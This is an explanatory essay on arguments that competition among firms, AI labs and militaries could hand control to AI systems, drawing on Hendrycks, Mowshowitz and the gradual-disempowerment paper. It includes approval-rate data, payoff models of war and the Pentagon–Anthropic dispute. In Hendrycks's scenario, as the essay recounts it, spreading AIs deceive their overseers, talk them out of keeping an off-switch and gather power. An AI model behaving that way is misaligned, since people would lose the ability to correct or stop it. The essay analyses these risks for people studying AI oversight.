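# Competitive Pressure and the Handover of Control to AI

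## What the argument says

A firm or state is under competitive pressure when it will lose customers, money or security unless it matches its rivals. Some writers on AI safety argue that this pressure could pass control of companies, armies and eventually whole societies to AI systems without anyone wanting that outcome. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, set out the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a March 2023 paper. He returned to it that June in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, written with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, which lists an "AI race" as one of four sources of catastrophe.

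### A programmer and an approve button

Programmers already face a small version of the choice. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software for programmers. By default, it originally asked the programmer to approve every file change and every command. Anthropic conceded in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this prevented programmers from starting a large task and walking away. Constant clicking also led people to stop paying close attention to what they approved, which Anthropic's engineers called "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

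Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how little protection users' approvals provided. Users approved 97% of the prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time once they had clicked through fifty or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Business customers who let the checker replace the prompts ship about 25% more pull requests (batches of code changes awaiting review). In August 2026 Anthropic began to make the checker the default.

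These figures come from a company reporting on its own product. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a careless click, and the teams that switched may already have been more productive. Still, a person who approves nearly everything adds delay and catches little, and only a large error in the figures would change that conclusion.

A human is in the loop when a person must approve each decision before the system acts on it, as with the original prompts. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Experienced users of Claude Code had been moving toward this on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which they approved fewer single steps but interrupted more often. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and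 nobody can step in in time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who started an agent (a program that works through a long task by itself) at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests, which are sets of changes to accept or refuse. If nobody was watching, the engineer was out of the loop for every command that night but back in the loop when reviewing the changes in the morning. The terms apply to particular decisions, so the same person can be in the loop for one decision and out of it for another.

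Oversight means people checking what an AI does, with the power to correct or stop it. Delegation means letting an AI make a decision that a person used to make. A programmer can delegate a lot and still keep some oversight. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of single commands, so people who approve commands with little checking may still be reading the plans.

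### The five steps

Hendrycks worries about what happens when every firm and army faces this trade over every decision, including the largest. Both 2023 papers contain the following steps, though neither numbers them this way.

1. AIs come to decide better, faster and more cheaply than people.
2. Human checking then costs its user more than it saves, so whoever drops it gains.
3. Rivals must follow or lose, unless a rule binds them all.
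4. The handover is hard to undo.
5. What then runs things does not serve people.

Hendrycks supports the first step partly with a comparison of hardware speeds. Microprocessors operate roughly a million to a billion times faster than neurons, and an AI thinking a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 11 days for each second of the person's thought. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage, since a large model performs billions of operations for every word it writes. But the step only requires AIs to be better on balance, taking price into account, at the decisions that matter to a business or a general staff.

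Hendrycks describes how the second step could happen. At first, overseers check an AI's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, the firm removes the oversight to save money. Its instructions then become less specific. A company that used to describe each advertisement in detail tells the AI to produce a new campaign, and gives it a bank account and the power to hire and fire people to do so. A pilot programme in Utah plans to reduce oversight in phases. As reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, an AI from the company Doctronic handles the renewal of existing prescriptions. Doctors review every case in the first phase, the company checks a 10% sample in the second, and the third uses random sampling. In the first five months, the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. The pilot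 was still in its first phase in August 2026.

A long clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. A thousand decisions without a fault are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a fault rate of about one in 330. That rate is acceptable if a fault means a late parcel. If it means a ruined company or a dead patient, checking may have been worth its price all along, and the person paying for it would have had no way to tell. The second step could therefore come true either because checking has really become a waste or because it only looks like one to whoever approves the budget.

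The third step makes the argument one about groups facing a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than joint restraint would. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two firms each earn 10 while both keep human checks. If one drops the checks, it earns 12 and the other earns 5. If both drop them, neither has an advantage, accidents reduce both firms' profits, and each earns 8. A firm earns more without the checks whether its rival keeps them (12 rather than 10) or drops them (8 rather than 5), so both drop them and earn 8 instead of 10. Hendrycks and colleagues give carbon emissions as another example of this problem, and compare a company that refuses AI to a clothing maker that kept its manual looms.

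The argument works only if the 8 is lower than the 10. Claude Code's prompts don't seem to meet that condition. If the automated checker does catch more, everyone who gives up the prompts is better off, and there is nothing to restrain. The trap arises only when checks prevent harms that the firm would not bear right away, such as harm to strangers or to its own position in ten years.

The argument also assumes that no binding rule prevents the handover. American law has long limited prescribing to licensed professionals, so no clinic could undercut another by leaving out the doctor. Utah waived its rules for Doctronic. The head of the state's medical licensing board told the Associated Press that the board learned of the programme only from news reports of its launch, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Eleven members then asked the state to halt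 it. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI. A rule can stop the handover while it is in force, but the incentive to escape it remains.

The fourth step is that the handover is hard to undo. This turns a business decision into a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or reverse what AI systems do on important matters. A firm that has dismissed the people who knew the work cannot reverse that decision as easily as a programmer can turn the prompts back on. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a gradual slide into dependence, in which AIs make the affairs they run faster and more complex, the only workable response is to use more AI, and people have less and less reason to learn the skills they would need to take over again. Hendrycks adds that people are more likely to switch off an AI that is easy to switch off than one built into daily operations, so over time the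 AIs left are the ones that are hard to remove.

The steps are different kinds of claims, and evidence for one kind gives little support to another. The claim that AIs will make better decisions than people is a prediction about AI. The claims that checking those decisions will stop being worthwhile, and that rivals must then follow those who stop, are about incentives and can be examined in existing markets. The claim about irreversibility is partly about AI and partly about institutions. The last step is a prediction about how AIs will behave or what will happen to people in a world that AIs run.

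The conclusion needs all five steps. If people remain better judges than AIs, or if checking still pays for itself, nobody has a reason to stop checking. If rivals need not follow, a careful firm can keep checking and survive. If the handover is easy to reverse, people will take control back when things go badly. And if whatever is in control serves people, the handover is little cause for alarm. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this last objection, arguing that people are selfish, close-minded and incompetent, that an AI that shared their aims could do better on every count, and that refusing to hand over control could be the grave mistake. The conclusion is also less likely than any single step. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, all five have about a 33% chance, which makes the conclusion unlikely but is still a very high risk of catastrophe.

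### Two versions of the last step

Hendrycks's own reason for the fifth step is that selection will make AIs selfish, by which he means that their behaviour will spread them or their traits at people's expense, whether or not they intend it. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes do better for its owner, and more owners will copy it. Dishonest AIs can spread this way even though nobody wants dishonesty, because owners choose the AIs that get results. Hendrycks holds that AIs meet the standard conditions for natural selection, and that careful developers cannot prevent the outcome alone, because others will build less scrupulous AIs.

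The other version of the argument does not depend on AIs being selfish. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz holds that people can lose control even if every AI does what its owner tells it to. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he endorses the view that small, steady improvements are enough, with no AI seeking power, once machines outcompete people as workers, decision makers, artists and even companions. This slow loss of human influence is called gradual disempowerment. A reliable method for building unselfish AIs, if every developer adopted it, would resolve Hendrycks's concern but not Mowshowitz's.

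The English writer Samuel Butler anticipated both versions in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter printed in *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He argued that machines were developing as species do, only much faster, that people were giving them more power every day, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to look after people well. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, then people's servitude had begun, which corresponds to the fourth step of the argument. Butler says little about why people who saw all this coming would carry on regardless, whereas Hendrycks explains it by competition.

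AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives a shorter argument that does not depend on competition in its 2024 wiki entry *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. It also has five steps: (1) AIs become much more competent than people at making decisions; (2) people therefore allocate most decisions to them wherever competence matters; (3) AIs can also take over decisions that nobody gave them, by manipulating the situation; (4) people therefore lose control of the future; and (5) that future is bad by human values. A world government with no rivals could lose control this way simply because it wanted good decisions. The argument is therefore broader than Hendrycks's, and harder to answer with a treaty, because a treaty removes the fear of falling behind but not the desire for better decisions.

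AI Impacts raises the main objection to its own argument, which is that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" on their behalf. A route planner has better information about the roads than any driver, but the driver still picks the destination. This objection works well for narrow tools but has less force against an AI with a vague brief, a budget and staff, because its owner has also delegated the choice of goals. Hendrycks's version adds that competition may prevent owners who see the danger from keeping more of the decisions for themselves, even if they want to.

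### Why this is not the usual takeover story

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that talk of losing control of AI typically refers to a takeover by a capable AI whose goals conflict with ours. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

In an appendix to the March 2023 paper, Hendrycks uses a table to contrast his argument with an older fear. In the older view, faulty training produces an AI that intends to disempower humanity, the only AI that matters is the one inside the leading laboratory, and safety requires only aligning an AI to a person (making it pursue what that person wants). In his view, many AIs act in the world at once, they can behave selfishly with or without intent, and the danger is that evolutionary forces gradually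 reduce people to a second-class species. People hand over control willingly, through a series of decisions that are each sensible.

Hendrycks wrote both columns, and a defender of the older view might not accept the first, which has "any amount of misalignment" ending in doom. The two pictures also become similar towards the end. In his longer scenario, the AIs that have spread most come to deceive their overseers, talk them out of keeping an off-switch, and deliberately gather power. This looks much like a takeover by many AIs instead of one. The difference is how they got there, and it still affects what to do. Training an AI well removes the danger if the danger is one badly trained AI, but if Hendrycks is right, a laboratory that does so may still lose its customers to a less scrupulous competitor.

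## Firms: why human checks get dropped, and whether obedient AI would help

### How a firm stops checking

In Hendrycks's account, a company that has stopped checking its AI and then given it vaguer instructions, a budget and staff is only partway through handing over control. He expects such AIs to control other AIs as well, and eventually to make the strategic decisions that chief executives now make. He also expects companies that resist, or try to bargain over the terms, to lose to companies that don't.

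A firm that gives an AI vaguer instructions could lose much of its ability to check the AI's work without ever deciding to check less. A person can compare an advertisement with a detailed description of what the firm wanted. But if the instruction was to produce a campaign like last year's successes, the person has little to compare the result with until the sales figures arrive, after the company has spent the money.

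Hendrycks and colleagues extend the account from one company to a whole economy in a story called "Autonomous Economy". Companies hand entire departments to AIs to keep up with one another, until business moves too fast for people to follow. When the most widespread AIs begin to do harm, people have already lost the skills to run things themselves and can hardly switch the AIs off.

Lost skills matter even before a firm tries to take work back from an AI, because it also needs people who know the work to check what the AI does. A lawyer who has never drafted a contract will probably miss a bad clause in one that an AI drafted. An employer can preserve these skills by making staff do some of the work by hand, but that costs money, and a rival can skip it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the end point to the film *WALL-E*, where machines look after a helpless human race. The comparison is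 an illustration, not evidence. A firm can lose the ability to take work back without reaching that extreme, since one generation of staff that never learns the work is enough to leave it with nobody who can do it.

### What a check is worth

An example with invented numbers shows when a firm will drop a check and when it should. Reviewing one AI decision costs $30 in reviewer time and delay, and the reviewer catches every error. An error that gets through costs the firm $5,000 and outsiders another $5,000.

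| Error rate | Loss the firm avoids per review | Loss everyone avoids per review | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 | $100 | Keeps the review |
| 0.5% | $25 | $50 | Drops it, though it is still worth having |
| 0.2% | $10 | $20 | Drops it, and rightly |

At a 1% error rate, the firm pays $30 for a review that avoids an expected loss of $50, so it keeps the review. When the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, the review saves the firm only $25, so the firm drops it, even though it would still have saved the firm and outsiders a combined $50. The review stops being worth its cost to the firm at an error rate of 0.6%, which is $30 divided by the firm's $5,000 loss per error, but it remains worth its cost to everyone together until the rate falls to 0.3%. Between those two rates, the firm drops a check that is worth more to everyone together than it costs.

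In this example, the incentive to drop the review does not depend on competition, which Hendrycks calls the driving force behind the handover. Even a monopolist would gain by dropping the review at 0.5%, because half of the loss falls on other people. A monopolist could still keep it out of conscience or caution, at a net cost of $5 per decision. A firm whose rivals have dropped the review and cut their prices by $5 may not survive doing the same.

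One remedy is therefore to make the firm legally liable for the outsiders' loss. Its own expected loss at 0.5% then rises to $50, and the review is worth its cost again. This holds for the monopolist and for every competitor, so no firm gains an advantage by skipping the review.

The most obvious limit of liability is that it comes after the harm, as the Ford Pinto case described by Hendrycks and colleagues shows. In the 1960s Ford was losing sales to imported cars and set out to design and build the Pinto in 25 months. The gas tank sat near the rear bumper, where it could explode in a collision. A jury held Ford liable, but only after people had burned to death. The threat of a verdict protects people only if the firm expects it and takes it seriously beforehand. It protects them poorly if the damage exceeds everything the firm owns or can't be traced to a particular decision. Some harms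 also have no plaintiff, such as a profession forgetting how to do its work. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want regulation that applies before the harm, with people in the loop for key decisions, so that someone double-checks whatever can't be reversed.

In the table, the firm drops the check because the AI gets better, but it can also drop the check when the AI has not improved. If the error rate stays at 1% and reviewers catch only half of the errors, a review saves the firm $25, which is less than its $30 cost. A reviewer as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, would save the firm only $6.80. The firm would also drop the check if rivals' AIs answered customers in seconds, so that waiting for a person lost orders and raised the cost of a review to $60. Fading skills make reviewers catch fewer errors, and faster business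 makes each review more expensive. Both are worse reasons for dropping the check than an improving AI, since the errors stay as common as before.

A firm can also replace the reviewer with another machine. A checker as good as Anthropic's, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would save the firm $44.50 per decision at a 1% error rate and would probably cost far less than $30. It would let fewer errors through than the tired reviewer, which would benefit outsiders as well as the firm. This is progress if the concern is accidents. But Hendrycks's argument is about who can still correct the system, and by that standard the firm has handed over more control, because no person has looked at the decision.

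### Programmers, laboratories and everyone else

Software is where people have most visibly stopped approving each step an AI takes. Claude Code's users were already moving away from approving actions one at a time before Anthropic made its automated checker the default, so people do give up checks that slow them down and catch little. The argument also depends on whether teams that kept the approval prompts lost business to teams that dropped them, which Anthropic's figures don't show. Dropping checks is also less risky in software, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code.

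The AI laboratories compete more fiercely, and Hendrycks and colleagues took much of their evidence from them. When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a race was starting that day. Another Microsoft executive wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things that could be fixed later. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money to compete with better-funded rivals. Safety-minded staff left it to found Anthropic, which later concluded that it had to sell products too. Hendrycks and colleagues infer that the good values of people at such companies "do not stand a chance" against the pressure. That conclusion is too strong to draw from the history of two companies, both of which needed a great deal of money to do their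 research at all, but the history does show that a company founded to be more careful still has to compete.

Laboratories also have an unusual incentive to delegate, because they can use AI to build better AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times faster than a person, making decades of progress in a few months. Some speed-up has already happened, though a much smaller one. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. A laboratory that refused such help would soon fall behind one that accepted it, which is a clear example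 of the third step of the argument.

However, METR measured pace, not supervision. Anthropic's staff could in principle read everything their AIs produce and still work twice as fast. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they do, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

The standard solution to a collective action problem is for the parties to agree on restraint. Such an agreement can be illegal for companies, because competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an unlawful agreement, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement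 on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

The suit gives cautious executives another reason to stay silent about a slowdown. It also suggests that a rule binding all the laboratories would have to come from a government, or at least have a government's permission. But an allegation doesn't establish what the law is, and speaking in favour of a slowdown is very different from signing an agreement to slow down.

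In most of the economy, by contrast, firms that refuse AI do not yet seem to be going under. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a Fortune article of December 2026, gives Census Bureau survey figures in which only a quarter of US businesses use AI, with use at work rising gradually. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

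This is evidence against the claim that firms must now follow their rivals or lose to them. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the argument applies only once AIs do the work better and more cheaply, and rivals have little to fear from a firm that sees no effect on its profits. In the same Census figures, AI use is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, which fits the idea that firms adopt AI when they have something to gain. Slow adoption also gives governments time to write rules before most firms depend on AI. And a firm can use AI while handing over almost no control, as when its staff ask a chatbot to polish their letters.

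### Phase 1 and Phase 2

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people could lose control even if every AI obeyed its owner, and he divides the problem into two phases. In "Phase 1", people have to get AIs to obey and prevent catastrophic misuse along the way, and failure is fatal. In "Phase 2", which people reach only if Phase 1 succeeds, they have to keep effective control of the future while AIs outdo them at practically everything by a growing margin.

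The clearest early version of his idea is in *Stages of Survival*, a 2023 essay that sorts possible futures by who controls the AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AIs roughly as capable as people at everything). Even if people controlled every AGI, he wrote, they would have to keep choosing to. He worried that many different groups might "choose to loosen their control over AGI systems to gain an advantage", or loosen it by mistake or for fun. One group, or a few that coordinate, could decide to keep control and stick to it. But if millions of people have such an AI, he thinks somebody will set theirs free, and he doubts that any ordinary deterrent would prevent it.

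A companion essay, *Types and Degrees of Alignment*, likewise argues that good alignment is not enough, and that the surrounding dynamics must also lead people to choose to remain in control or somehow leave them unable to choose otherwise. A reader objected that people who can't choose otherwise are not in control. That objection seems too strong, since people sometimes bind themselves in advance, as when a country adopts a constitution that a bare majority can't amend. He explains in *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*, his newsletter from that week, that he wrote both essays for a contest that invited entrants to change a grant-maker's mind about the probability of doom. Soon afterwards, in *AI 16 AI in the UK*, he described the question of whether alignment would save anyone from what happens after it as an "under-considered problem". The comments under that newsletter already use the name "Phase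 2".

The phases overlap more than their numbering implies. Firms are already delegating to AIs that nobody has fully aligned, and the habits and dependencies they build will still be there if Phase 1 succeeds.

Mowshowitz set out the two phases at length in response to *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people to work and think for them. The second safeguard is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it. It would disappear if machines replaced people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect votes and purchases to lose force as well. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little reason to make sure its citizens are represented. Trouble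 in one system also spreads to the others, because companies that grow rich by replacing people can use the money to influence the laws that might have stopped them.

Mowshowitz agrees with nearly all of this, though he puts less weight on taxes and more on people's power to strike, rebel or not turn up for work. He adds a premise that he thinks the paper leaves unstated, which is that owners will increasingly set up their AIs to act without them because that is more efficient, and those who refuse will lose to those who don't. This gives two separate ways to lose control. Owners could lose control of their AIs, as Mowshowitz describes, or everybody else could lose control over the owners, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. The second could happen even if every shareholder kept firm control of every AI.

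### Would owners let it happen?

Critics reply that owners of obedient AIs would not give up power, because doing so is plainly against their interest. Shareholders own a company to benefit from it, and none of them would benefit from ending up powerless or dead. They could ask their AIs where things were heading and what to do about it, and people too busy to manage their affairs could have an AI represent them. On this view, people would become powerless on a large scale only if a great many of them ignored good advice.

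Kulveit and colleagues answer that institutions already constrain the people who nominally lead them. A chief executive who kept people in charge at the expense of profit would have to explain this to the board, and the board would have to explain it to investors, who could sell their shares. Everyone in that chain might prefer a world run by people and still be unable to bring it about alone. Good advice doesn't remove this difficulty. In the illustration above, an honest adviser who served only the firm would recommend dropping the review at an error rate of 0.5%.

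The same adviser might also tell every firm to support a law that binds them all, and Mowshowitz partly concedes this point to the critics. He thinks that asking an aligned AI, smarter than its owners, how to prevent gradual disempowerment "could work". But he would not want it as the main plan, and it fails if somebody first takes an irreversible step, such as making very powerful AIs available to everyone.

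Much of the dispute is about how much growth owners give up by staying in charge. Take two owners who start with equal assets (the numbers are again invented). One gives an AI full control and grows by 12% a year, while the other keeps the final say and grows by 10%. After twenty years the careful owner still holds 41% of their combined assets, which is hardly disempowerment. If full AI control brings growth of 50% a year instead, the careful owner's share falls to 4% after only ten years. The critics' argument therefore works only if the lost growth is small or a rule makes everyone accept it, while Mowshowitz's requires a large loss and rules that fail. His argument also requires that the larger rival can outbid the smaller one for things both must have, such as land and energy, or can rewrite the rules. Otherwise falling behind is not ruinous, because the careful owner grows richer in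 both cases.

The critics must also assume that an owner can leave the daily decisions to an AI and keep the power to redirect it. Keeping a power that is rarely used slows nothing down, but the owner has to know that the AI is obedient. Establishing that is itself a check that takes resources, and a less careful rival can skip it. The owner also has to understand enough to know when to step in. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on a later paper that Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, Mowshowitz argues that people who hold control in name but can't exercise it have lost it. He expects laws that require human sign-off to fare badly for the same reason. The people signing would know that they couldn't improve on the AI's decision and that they could lose their jobs for arguing with it, and some would simply act as a front for an AI. Claude Code's users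 approve nearly every prompt, which gives his view some support, but they reject a much larger share of the plans they see, so people may keep a real say over aims.

Even if the critics are right about owners, their argument applies only to people who own something. Hendrycks and colleagues expect mass unemployment to leave many people dependent on whoever owns the AIs, and a shareholder's wish to stay in power would not protect workers whose labour is no longer needed. Those workers could not gain leverage by striking, so their safety would depend on their votes still having influence, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would.

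## War: speed, fear of defeat and automatic retaliation

If competition can push people out of decisions anywhere, it should do so in war. An army that keeps its human checks too long may lose a war, a more serious loss than the customers a firm might lose for the same reason. There is also no court or regulator with the power to hold two enemies to the same rule.

### How speed feeds on itself

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a feedback loop between the use of AI and the speed of combat. Sensors on a modern battlefield produce more information than a staff can read, so commanders use AI to sort it and suggest what to do. This lets them act sooner, which leaves the enemy less time to respond. The enemy then uses AI to keep up, combat gets faster again, and people on both sides have less time to weigh each decision. Eventually nobody can follow the battle well enough to command it, and people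 have to leave the decisions to AIs.

In the story "Automated Warfare", military leaders insist for years on a human in the loop for major decisions. A new weapon then shortens warning times, and the leaders begin to fear an attack that would cripple them before they could respond. They reluctantly give AIs the power to retaliate. They would prefer a world in which every country automated less, but they don't trust their enemies to hold back.

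The loop works only where deciding sooner gives an advantage. Speed matters when defenders have seconds to shoot down a missile, but much less when launching an offensive that takes weeks to prepare. It therefore explains the automation of small, urgent decisions better than the automation of strategy. The exception is a weapon fast enough to make a strategic decision urgent, such as a missile that could destroy a government within minutes.

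### Flash war and the value of a human check

Hendrycks and colleagues use "flash war" to mean a spiral of automated attacks and counter-attacks too fast for people to stop. They base the idea on the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars of share value vanished in minutes. According to the American regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, prices steadied after a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a key futures contract for five seconds. The market soon recovered.

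The exchange could impose a pause because buyers and sellers were all trading on its system, but two armies share no such system. Each could build a pause into its own weapons, but if only one side paused, the other could keep firing at it. Governments have already considered automatic retaliation. A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, which might later strike back with no person involved.

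The best-known argument for keeping a person involved in decisions to retaliate comes from the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On September 26, 1983, he was on duty near Moscow when the early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles. Protocol required him to treat the warning as real, but he judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. The system had malfunctioned. Hendrycks and colleagues think a Soviet nuclear counterattack would otherwise have been likely. That is hard to know, because his superiors could have doubted the warning too.

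Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles than the handful on his screen. He was relying on knowledge of how Americans would be likely to start a war, which no satellite measured. A programmer could give a machine the same rule, but only after thinking of it, so a human check is most useful in cases the designers did not foresee.

People are not reliable checks, however. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Arkhipov had time to argue, which a person watching a flash war would not. Petrov faced an extraordinary alarm, whereas a soldier who approves targets all day is in much the same position as the testers who clicked through Claude Code's prompts.

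### A 10% risk against a 99% chance of defeat

Leaders who know all this might still automate if they fear defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons and a 99% chance of losing a war without them. If those leaders believe defeat would end their nation, they might accept a 10% risk of human extinction. The numbers are illustrative, but a simple model shows when the reasoning holds.

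In a simple model of a coming war, defeat scores 0, victory scores 1 and catastrophe scores −K, so K measures how far catastrophe lies below defeat, in units of the gap between defeat and victory. Matched sides have even odds, and a side that automates alone has a 99% chance of victory if there is no catastrophe. Each side that automates adds an independent 10% risk of a catastrophe that hits both. A side that automates alone therefore has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.99 − 0.1K.

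| Own choice | Rival keeps human control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human control | 0.5 | 0.009 − 0.1K |
| Automate | 0.891 − 0.1K | 0.405 − 0.19K |

If K is below 3.91, automating is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 3.91 and 4.4, it is better only if the rival automates, so each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too, and inspections might be enough to maintain mutual restraint. Above 4.4, restraint is better whatever the rival does. At every value of K, both sides do better if neither automates than if both do, even if catastrophe is no worse than defeat.

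The trap therefore arises only if leaders see the gap between defeat and catastrophe as less than about four times the gap between victory and defeat. That would be a strange view of human extinction, which would include their own people, but it is less strange for a ruler who expects defeat to mean his own death. Leaders have also taken large risks before. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", though he also looked for a way out.

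Leaders can fall into the trap more easily by doubting the risk. If they believe that automation carries a 1% risk instead of 10%, automating is the better choice whatever the rival does, for any K up to about 48. A leader could then regard extinction as dozens of times worse than defeat and still automate. Nobody has good statistics on losing control of a superhuman AI, so a government that wants the weapon can easily settle on a low figure.

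The case for automating also depends heavily on the assumption that war is coming. Suppose that war has only a one in ten chance, that peace scores 0.5, and that automation carries its 10% risk even in peacetime. A country then does better not to automate, even if its rival has. But looking weak may invite an attack, so a country's leaders can't treat the chance of war as fixed.

### What armies have automated

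The war in Ukraine puts both armies under about as much pressure as any army is likely to face. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Yet each drone in a typical strike still has its own pilot, and hitting one target with a first-person-view drone takes three to six people. Software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is already routine. The paper states both that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, so how far Russia has got is unclear.

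These drones are being automated mainly because of jamming, rather than because human decisions are slow. Jamming cuts the radio link between drone and pilot, and a drone that can finish its attack alone is still useful when that happens. It also needs fewer people. This route to automation differs from the loop that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but the result is the same, because nobody can step in once the link is gone. The large crews are some evidence against a rapid handover, though they may only show that the software is not yet good enough.

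The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that, contrary to many news reports, American policy does not forbid weapons that choose their own targets. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do that by deciding when, where and why to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. Senior officials must approve such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement for "urgent military need". Officials have also said that the United States may be compelled to develop these weapons if its competitors do, which closely matches the third step of the argument.

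The directive has gaps where speed matters most. It does not cover cyber operations, so a system like MonsterMind would fall outside it. CSIS's researchers also say that officials still apply the definition to the individual drone or missile, even though the software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones increasingly makes the more important decision.

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) in June, ordering an update of the directive within 90 days. He also ordered that military AI be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it, but complained that bureaucracy had slowed adoption while competitors used autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. A Senate committee's draft defence bill is firmer. It would require that operators be able to intervene and would bar AI from any decision to launch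 a nuclear weapon, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House version of the bill is vaguer.

The Pentagon is moving quickly to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026 and planners aim to have operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A congressional watchdog found in October that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

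Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. About 30 countries want a ban, but the United States does not. The forum decides by consensus, so one government can block a treaty. Even allies who favour human oversight use wording that lets each government decide what is appropriate. Britain's wording is "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's is "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

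Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, and the statement does not cover AIs that detect attacks or advise the people who decide. The model above may explain why nuclear weapons were the easiest place to agree. Nuclear war makes K so high that each side does better by showing restraint whatever its rival does, so neither leader had to trust the other. Restraint is much harder to agree on for drones, because giving AI control of a single drone carries little risk of catastrophe and offers an immediate advantage.

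### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also try to set limits. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Liang recounts. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose defence systems to spying or sabotage.

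The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately, even after it decided to drop Anthropic. It cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, but required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, through a targeting and intelligence system called Maven.

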